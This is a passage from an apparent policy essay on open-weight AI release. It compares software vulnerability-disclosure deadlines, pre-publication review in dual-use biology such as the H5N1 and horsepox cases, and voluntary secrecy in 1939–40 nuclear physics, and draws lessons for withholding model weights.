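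Organizations that controlled a product could still change it. Subversion's developers patched theirs, and the day after the announcement, Firefox stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. But nobody could make the change for all the companies that had built SHA-1 into their own systems. Those companies had already ignored 13 years of warnings, and a general deadline put little pressure on any one of them.

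Model weights are easier to withhold than the PDF program was, because nobody can rebuild them from a description of the model. But a developer that publishes a demonstration of a dangerous capability, or a method for producing it, could still reveal more than it meant to.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find, and two of the best-known disclosure policies changed within days of each other in November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Attackers have AI too, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret until the vendor has fixed it. They can also turn a patch into an attack almost immediately, so Silvanovich sees no point in withholding the details for another 30 days while users update.

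Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not it has been fixed. The period will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Vendors objected to an immediate cut, warning that it would expose unfixed flaws and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Even the gradual schedule is demanding, since the average repair in 2021 took 52 days.

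Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic has seen more cases of different finders reporting the same flaw, and expects different models to find the same flaws increasingly often. The policy makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in technical standards.

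OpenAI has concentrated on handling the volume of AI-found bugs. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's October plan has five stages and lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

These changes, at least for software, make long periods of secrecy harder to defend. AI models are driving them, and open-weight models will contribute more as they improve. A developer that proposes withholding weights for a year so that vendors can fix their products would give them far more time than security researchers now think safe for a single flaw. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can find a flaw independently but cannot easily produce a trained model. However, another developer may publish a model that finds the same flaws.

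### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against adopting practices from computer security without checking that the same conditions held in AI. OpenAI had already delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term. Some critics of the delay also used arguments from security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed them to prepare.

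Shevlane and Dafoe asked what publication adds for each side. For attackers, that depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more:

- How many people will work on a defense once they know of the danger?
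- Is an effective defense possible?
- How hard is it to get that defense to everyone who needs it?

Disclosure periods suit software flaws because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that a plan for a centrifuge that enriches uranium for nuclear weapons doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

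Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble these harder cases, because it can imitate people and so exploit habits that are hard to change. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People can't stop recognizing each other by voice. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their models to get past it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of openness, so their conclusion was not a complete argument for secrecy.

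The questions about attackers have worrying answers for model weights. Few criminals could pay to train a frontier model, so publication gives them something they could not have made. Shevlane and Dafoe noted in an appendix that weights are especially useful to people who can't afford training. Weights are also a nearly complete tool, whereas someone who reads a Project Zero report usually has to do much more work to turn it into an attack. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which somewhat limits how much attackers gain from the weights.

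One part of the framework conflicts with using marginal risk as a release test. Shevlane and Dafoe would not let researchers excuse a publication because it adds little to earlier work or because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This seems too strict for a single release, since withholding a duplicate of a model that anyone can download prevents nothing. But it is the right question for a shared policy, because each developer could otherwise use other developers' releases to excuse its own.

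The answers to the questions about defenders depend on the harm. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe had mainly fake text and voices in mind. Models that can break into computers are a more favorable case, because the flaws they find are ordinary software flaws that the software's owners can patch, and defenders can use the same model to look for them. Biology is much less favorable. A model that helps someone make a virus may also help vaccine researchers, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine.

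### What carries over to model weights

A software flaw usually has an owner and can be patched. An AI model may enable many harms at once, including some nobody has thought of, and no one owns the weakness that a fake voice or a new virus exploits. These differences affect some clauses of a release policy much more than others.

| Clause | Project Zero's rule | For model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Serious flaws the team finds in other people's products and Google's own | Does not carry over: one model may enable many harms |
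| Test | The report demonstrates the flaw, and the vendor can check it | Does not carry over: evaluators have to predict what users will do |
| Decision-maker | The finder, who holds every vendor to the same deadline | Carries over poorly: the developer usually wants to publish |
| Conditions | The finder warns the vendor privately and often suggests a fix | Carries over: developers can warn defenders and supply tools |
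| Timing | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | Carries over where a named defender can act in time |
| Enforcement | Publication exposes a vendor that is too slow | Does not carry over: it puts no pressure on the developer |

The enforcement clause is the hardest part to apply to open-weight AI. A security deadline puts pressure on the vendor, which would prefer to wait, and the finder can carry out the threat to publish with little harm. Project Zero argues that publishing the occasional unpatched flaw barely helps attackers, because they need other flaws as well and a patch usually follows soon. It relies mostly on its own observations, but the argument is plausible for 95 flaws in eleven years. A developer that publishes dangerous weights because the defenders were late, however, does lasting harm. Coordinated disclosure also offers no way to restrain a developer that refuses to wait. Researchers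 who publish a flaw early mostly risk their reputation, though sites such as GitHub have rules on exploit code.

A waiting period makes most sense for the risk of hacking. Before publishing the weights, a developer could use the model to search important software for flaws, report them and give vendors 30 or 90 days to respond. The flaws found with GLM-5.3 before its release are a precedent. The increase in repeat discoveries makes such a search more useful. If different models tend to find the same flaws, fixing the ones this model finds also removes many that attackers would find with it. The search will still miss some flaws, especially those that a fine-tuned version could find, and some systems will stay unpatched long after the waiting period. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers.

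For sexual images of real people, a delay would achieve very little, because the people depicted have no vulnerability they could fix in the meantime. For biological weapons, the value of a delay depends on which defense the developer is waiting for. Vaccines would take too long, but the DNA companies in Marks's example are identifiable defenders that could start screening orders fairly quickly if they chose to. Forcing them to do so would probably require new legislation, which is unlikely to pass in 90 days.

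## Review before publication in dual-use biology

Biologists have relied more than security researchers on review before publication, in which editors or officials may ask authors to leave out part of a finding. A security researcher who finds a flaw can warn the company that will fix it, but a biologist who learns how to make a virus more dangerous usually has nobody comparable to warn.

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system is useful for designing both vaccines and weapons. A rule covering all dual-use research would apply to most of microbiology, so American officials settled on a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, defined it as research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products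 or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" excludes most basic science, but applying it still requires a lot of judgment from reviewers.

### How the rules came about

Biologists' best-known act of self-regulation set rules for doing experiments but left anyone free to publish the results. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They were worried about accidents, and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the danger.

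Concern about deliberate misuse grew after 2001, when Australian researchers reported that they had altered the mousepox virus so that it killed even vaccinated mice. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* lists this among several papers from the early 2000s that seemed to offer information to attackers, including one on the milk supply's vulnerability to botulinum toxin. The anthrax mailings in the weeks after the September 11 attacks also showed that bioterrorism was a real threat.

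In a joint statement published in February 2003, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals wrote that if an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. They left each editor to decide how to weigh harm against benefit.

The Fink report of 2004, by a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment before anyone began them, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a disease more contagious. Scientists would do most of the reviewing themselves, with a national board to advise them. The government set up NSABB in response, and in June 2007 the board proposed a framework for oversight. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the framework had still received no official response in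 late 2011. By then two papers on bird flu had reached the journals.

### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could start spreading that way. Both teams used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations into H5N1 and passed the virus from one ferret to the next until it spread through the air. Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with a human flu virus from the 2009 pandemic, and the hybrid also spread through the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, funded both projects.

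Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*, and the journals asked NSABB for advice. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had ever withheld the results of a publicly funded project at this stage because of possible misuse.

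In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the expected benefits, such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds for dangerous mutations, did not justify the risk that someone would make a weapon. The board recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments and giving the full versions to selected researchers. Its advice was not binding, but NIH agreed and both journals waited, as the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP recounts in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

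In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the risks. The pause lasted about a year. In February, after a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked NSABB to look at revised versions of both papers. On March 30 NSABB recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, in another unanimous vote (*Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision.

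The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it had first thought. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Kawaoka thought the board had also come to understand the benefits better, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. His team had explained that the surface protein of H5N1 viruses already circulating needed very few more mutations to support airborne spread, so people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

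*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. In the 14 years since, nobody is known to have used either to cause harm. That is consistent with the board's second opinion, but bioterrorism is so rare that we might have seen no harm even if the first was right. The board's reversal is more informative. Within four months, its experts went from unanimously opposing both papers to unanimously approving one and approving the other by a two-thirds majority, although the experiments had not changed. Anyone who asks a panel whether an AI model is too dangerous to release should expect similarly unstable answers.

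### Why redaction failed

The board also reversed itself for a practical reason. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes board member Ken Berns, a geneticist, as saying that there was no good international way to get the details to people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

The December plan depended on such a mechanism, because without one, redaction would have kept the mutations from the people watching for them. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, send them the methods securely and stop them from passing the methods on. Many of the people with the best claim to the details worked in countries where H5N1 was spreading among poultry, such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, so an American list of approved readers would have been politically awkward. The journals had planned to publish in March, which left about three months to build the system.

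Export law also made sharing harder. The Dutch government said Fouchier needed an export license to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, because European rules on dual-use goods also cover technical information about dangerous pathogens. The rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier thought his work qualified. He threatened to submit the paper without a license, then applied under protest and received one in April 2012. Erasmus went to court to establish that he had never needed it. A court in Haarlem sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a license. *Emerging viral threats and the simultaneity of the non-simultaneous* treats H5N1 as a case in which people began to see the circulation of information about a virus as more of a threat than the virus itself.

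Redaction might have achieved little even with a working system. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* (2012), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that once people know a result is possible, they can fill in the missing details much more easily. He thought this was probably even more true of virology than of computer security. He added that another journal would have taken the papers if *Science* and *Nature* had refused them. The data were also on networked computers, where a determined spy could probably reach them.

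Model weights suit this kind of withholding better than Fouchier's flu research did, because nobody can rebuild them from a description. His essential result was a short list of mutations, which a skilled virologist who knew the general idea might have rediscovered. Developers could also give vetted users access through a hosted service, an option NSABB did not have. They would still have to decide who qualifies, and Schneier's warning about theft applies to weights as much as to flu data.

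### Holding back a toxin's sequence until a defense existed

Schneier also wondered whether virologists could copy coordinated disclosure by working with vaccine makers, so that a vaccine became available when the results did. He admitted this would be hard, but a year later two papers on botulism applied a version of the idea.

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, antibodies that neutralize the toxin, but each works only against certain types. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a sick infant made a new type, which they called H. The existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against it. Authors normally have to put the genetic sequence for such a discovery in a public database. Barash and Arnon consulted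 federal agencies and, with the journal's agreement, withheld the sequence until an effective antitoxin was available.

This is the closest precedent for Marks's proposal to delay a model's release until society has a defense. The authors withheld one item, said what they were waiting for and published everything else. The defense already existed. Other laboratories that obtained the strain or its sequence found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. In 2015 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that type A antitoxins, including those doctors were already using, neutralized it completely.

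The waiting period ended within two years, and the danger behind it proved much smaller than the researchers had believed. One could call that a success, because the precaution did little harm and ended when the reason for it did. But the secrecy made the mistake harder to correct, since outsiders could not test the claim without the material. A developer that withholds a model because of its own alarming test results should immediately let independent evaluators examine the model to check the danger and test defenses.

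Type H was also an easy case. Antitoxins were an established defense, a few specialized laboratories could test them, and hardly anyone else needed the sequence while it was withheld. A developer whose model could help people make many different pathogens has no single antitoxin to wait for.

### Horsepox and the limits of journal review

Scientists believe that horsepox, a relative of smallpox, no longer exists in nature. In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had built the virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, funded the work. The virus was harmless to people, but critics objected that the paper showed others how to assemble a poxvirus. Smallpox, eradicated in the 1970s, is also a poxvirus.

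*PLOS ONE*'s committee for dual-use research reviewed the paper and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. *Science* and *Nature Communications* had declined it earlier, though not necessarily for security reasons. Authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, so the most permissive competent journal effectively decides whether it is published. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to journal editors as it does to AI developers.

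In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) was concerned mainly that outside experts had not seen the plan, and he left open whether publication was justified. The experts could have suggested building a virus of similar size without a deadly relative, or publishing the vaccine results without mentioning that the virus was synthetic. Neither option remained by the time a journal's committee saw the paper, because the virus already existed and the press had reported its synthesis in 2017.

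The few available figures suggest that journals rarely find anything to stop. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many of the field's journals, began screening manuscripts early. Its editors referred two of the roughly 14,000 manuscripts it received in 2002 to the society's publications board over security concerns. In a survey that David Resnik and colleagues published in 2011, only 12 of the 155 biomedical journals that replied (7.7%) had a written dual-use policy, and 9 (5.8%) had reviewed any dual-use research in the previous five years.

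Dangerous papers may be rare, or editors may miss them, since they choose reviewers for knowledge of the science and have no reason to look for danger if their journal lacks a policy. The figures don't reveal which explanation is correct, because nobody has counted what reviewers overlooked in a large sample of published papers. They do show that requiring review of every AI model would mostly produce paperwork and give reviewers little practice at recognizing the rare dangerous one.

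### From publication to funding

Journal editors see a project when it is nearly over. By then the virus exists, the team knows how to make it, and someone may have described it at a conference, as Fouchier did. The researchers have spent years on the work and need the publication for their careers. Editors can refuse the paper but have no power over the experiment. A funder can refuse to pay before anything dangerous exists, and can set conditions that last for the whole project.

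The US government expanded its oversight of dual-use biology between 2012 and 2024. On March 29, 2012, the day before NSABB announced its reversal on H5N1, the government told federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of dangerous result. In 2014 it required universities to do the same. That October it paused funding for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities) on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses. A review process replaced the pause in December 2017. A policy of May 2024 merged and widened these rules and was due to take effect a year later.

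On May 5, 2025, just before that date, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a stricter replacement. In response, NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended support for such research everywhere else, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later, on July 20, 2026. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work with a biological agent that is meant to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one, are almost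 the same seven as in 2012. But the policy drops the list of 15 agents, so it can apply to any pathogen. Research that meets the definition now loses its funding instead of being reviewed.

Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding. The scientist and a committee at their institution assess the risks and write a plan to prevent that outcome. A single independent board, which the agencies are setting up, then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funder. Journals receive only suggestions, including that editors "could consider" stricter review for such manuscripts. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks.

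In late 2026 the policy is in force but not fully implemented. Agencies had until mid-November to give institutions detailed guidance. On November 24 Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed none from NIH, and research that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused. The American Society for Microbiology has criticized the policy's definitions as too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society argues that shutting down the covered research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

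Moving oversight to the funder also leaves gaps. A ban on federal money doesn't stop a company from paying for the same experiment, and according to the policy itself, covering private research would require new laws or regulations. The ban would not have stopped the horsepox project, which a company financed in Canada, even though recreating an extinct virus is on the policy's list of outcomes. The policy also exempts purely computational work, including developing models and software, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. An AI developer that trains a model to design viruses is therefore outside the ban until someone proposes to make one of those viruses.

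### Two arguments about when to keep quiet

Some people bring the habits of computer security to biology and find biologists' secrecy suspicious. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who had moved into biosecurity about a year earlier, explained why the two fields differ in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). Computer security researchers try to break every new system, publish detailed accounts of how they did it and release tools that find more flaws. Kaufman thinks this has been very good for computers, because vendors, programmers and users can act on what they learn. In biology there is no vendor, a specific fix can take years, a general one may be impossible, and protection in the meantime can be enormously expensive.

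To show why caution can be reasonable, Kaufman imagines a world that automated its cars and surgery without ever developing computer security. Everything runs on old, easily broken software that nobody remembers how to repair, and it has survived only because the people who could break it are busy with other things. Publishing attack techniques there would be a disaster, and Kaufman thinks our bodies are in roughly the same position.

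The norm of caution he defends is common among people who worry about engineered pandemics. By his account, most biologists follow an older tradition that is even more open than that of computer security, because it developed when the main threats were natural and could not exploit published research. A shared AI policy would face a similar split, between people who see a model mainly as software and people who worry about what it could do in biology. Both groups could be right about different models, or about different abilities of the same model.

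In 2013 Esvelt realized that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could produce a gene drive, a genetic change that most offspring inherit and that can therefore spread through a whole wild species. A gene drive might be used against malaria, for example, but he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he woke the next day "in a cold sweat", wondering whether someone could turn it into a weapon. He told nobody, not even his adviser George Church, until he was confident that gene drives favored defense over attack.

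Esvelt had three reasons for thinking that gene drives would be hard to misuse. A gene drive is slow, since it spreads only from parents to offspring. It is easy to detect, because anyone who sequences an affected organism will see the CRISPR genes, which sexually reproducing species do not naturally have. And it is easy to counter, because a second drive can spread through the same population and overwrite the first. Before publishing in 2014, Esvelt and his colleagues consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that the technology would be hard to misuse. The team tested a drive in yeast only afterwards, along with a second one that replaced it.

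The same reasoning led him to unusual openness. He thought people should hear about a change to their environment before anyone built it, because they cannot opt out of it. He does not extend this to all of biology, since a pandemic virus can be fast, hard to detect and impossible to block. He proposed that experts confidentially review plans for work on such viruses before the experiments start. Most scientists now hide their plans for fear that a rival will finish first, so they get advice too late to use it.

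Esvelt's three tests are more specific than a general weighing of risks and benefits, and evaluators could apply them to a model by asking whether an attack made with it would be slow, obvious and easily countered. A flood of crude phishing emails might qualify, but a new pathogen would not. The process he followed is less reassuring, because at first it depended on one inventor who happened to think about misuse and was willing to wait. He told the podcast that he had no guidance, and he left open what an inventor should do with a technology that favors attack when someone else will probably discover it soon.

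### The two kinds of rule, clause by clause

The editors' statement of 2003 and the federal policy of 2026 are nearly opposite ways to control the same research.

| Clause | Journal editors, 2003 | US government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Papers submitted to the journals that signed | Federally funded work on biological agents that could produce any of seven outcomes |
| Test | Potential harm outweighs benefit to society | The work meets the definition of dangerous research |
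| Decision-maker | The editor | The funding agency, advised by an independent board |
| Conditions | Authors modify the paper | Institutions write and supervise a plan to reduce the risk |
| Timing | After the research, before publication | Before funding, with checks during the project |
| Enforcement | Rejection, after which authors can go elsewhere | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |

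The government's rule is stronger mainly because biologists depend on public money. Private companies finance nearly all frontier AI models, so no public agency can stop one by refusing a grant. A release policy would need leverage from elsewhere, such as legislation, customers or hosting platforms. Early review would still be useful, because a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from it. A final review would have to follow training, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. It would come less late than a journal's review, because the developer can still keep the weights private.

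The random audits in the 2026 policy would transfer fairly easily to AI release. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposed work could be dangerous, and they have an obvious reason to answer no. The independent board may therefore audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and a scientist's institution can lose its funding over a false declaration. AI developers also decide for themselves whether their models need closer review. Random audits would catch some of their mistakes without requiring anyone to review every model.

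## Secrecy by agreement in nuclear physics and cryptography

Physicists have gone further than biologists in withholding research voluntarily. In 1940 American journals stopped printing important work on nuclear fission, although no law required it, and sensitive papers stayed unpublished until after the Second World War. A similar attempt had failed in 1939. A milder arrangement for cryptography in the 1980s gradually fell out of use.

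### Szilard's attempt in 1939

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy, a process called fission. If each split also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it starts a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. In January 1939 fission had only just been discovered, and nobody yet knew whether it released neutrons.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his campaign from letters, cables and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists found the idea alien to science. In 1939 he tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who answered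 "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

Only two groups were doing the crucial experiment to test whether fission releases neutrons, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and reported in *Nature* in March that fission does release neutrons.

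The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to wait. On March 31 their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would submit papers as usual, so that the date would prove who came first, but journals would not print them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted both that a bomb was practical and that the secret could be kept.

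Joliot called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported that neutrons from fission had been observed in Washington. Szilard explained that these neutrons were of a harmless kind, and that the Washington group had since agreed to withhold its papers. Joliot decided to publish anyway. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account from 1945, gives a slightly different reason for the decision, which is that a letter had been sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

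Joliot's colleagues later recalled further reasons. He disliked secrecy in principle, and they could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If a rival published first, they might lose the credit and the money for their work on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies to leak to Germany. An open-weight developer could give nearly all of these reasons today.

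The Columbia group then published too. In April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research.

### Breit's committee in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to organize secrecy, but the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

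Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design. In May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that route without seeing its connection with fission. A rule that relied on authors to recognize their own dangerous papers would not have stopped either Turner's paper or the Berkeley one.

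Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organized the secrecy. He had just joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and proposed a censorship committee there. He then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors who had doubts about a paper on fission sent it to Breit, who mailed it to a handful of physicists and then told the editor whether to print it. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would get credit.

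Within weeks Breit's group controlled what American journals published on fission. Smyth described the arrangement as "purely voluntary" and very successful. For example, the discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review* in the following months, and Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details were not published until after the war. Most American physicists soon moved into war work, and after that the committee received hardly any papers.

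### The graphite measurements

The best-known result that physicists withheld in 1940 concerned graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was convenient if it was pure enough. The main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

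In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water but never got enough. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, also presents Bothe's measurement as the reason Germany gave up on graphite. It mentions speculation that boron and cadmium had contaminated his sample.

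*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) rejects this story. It gives absorption in millibarns, a measure of how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. Bothe arrived at 7.5 for pure carbon, just under the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. The modern figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. But the graphite Bothe tested really was bad, with a corrected value of 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the graphite the Americans made for their first reactor.

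The difference was mostly due to boron. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the boron by April 1941, and the German army knew about it when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The army concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans had access to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for steel. Fermi's secret measurement of 3.0 was nearly right, but Park and colleagues think he got it through experimental errors. When Fermi's colleagues repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

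Park and colleagues argue convincingly that Germany could not have built a graphite reactor in 1942. Fermi's figure might have sent German physicists looking for purer carbon in 1940, but they would still have needed the coke. The secrecy probably made less difference than Weart supposed. It also misled allies, since the French physicists who escaped to England favored heavy water, and the British followed them because they did not have Fermi's figure either.

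### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet project's leader, thought the lack of any American response to a discovery Flerov published in 1940 was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb project (quoted in Ptak, a blog on the history of science). A 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, in The New York Review of Books, says it is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have changed anything.

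Soviet spies had already supplied much better information. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a British report on how to make a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote. Officials did nothing at first, because the German army was approaching and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Holloway's account suggests that the journals' silence was a minor cause of the project. Still, a sudden stop in publication is informative. If an AI developer that had always published its weights withheld one model without explanation, its rivals would have reason to wonder what that model could do.

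### "Born secret" and the Progressive case

After the war Congress turned secrecy about nuclear weapons into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, revised in 1954, covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy. Such information is "restricted data" unless the government has released it. An official normally has to classify a document before it becomes secret, but restricted data are "born secret". The rule applies as soon as someone has the idea, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government file.

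In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had worked it out from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article because he thought the risk that it might help bring about a nuclear war outweighed the damage a mistaken ban would do to free speech. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

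So no appeals court decided whether the government can forbid people to publish what they have worked out for themselves. A born-secret rule for AI that restricted the weights of any sufficiently dangerous model as soon as training ended would raise that question again. It would also be harder to apply than the nuclear rule, because a physicist can usually tell whether an article is about bomb design, while nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its weights.

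### Disputes over papers and patents in cryptography

Cryptographers had their own conflict with the government in the late 1970s. Until then, most serious research on codes took place inside agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA reads foreign governments' communications and protects American ones, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Better public codes could help protect American data but would also make foreign messages harder to read.

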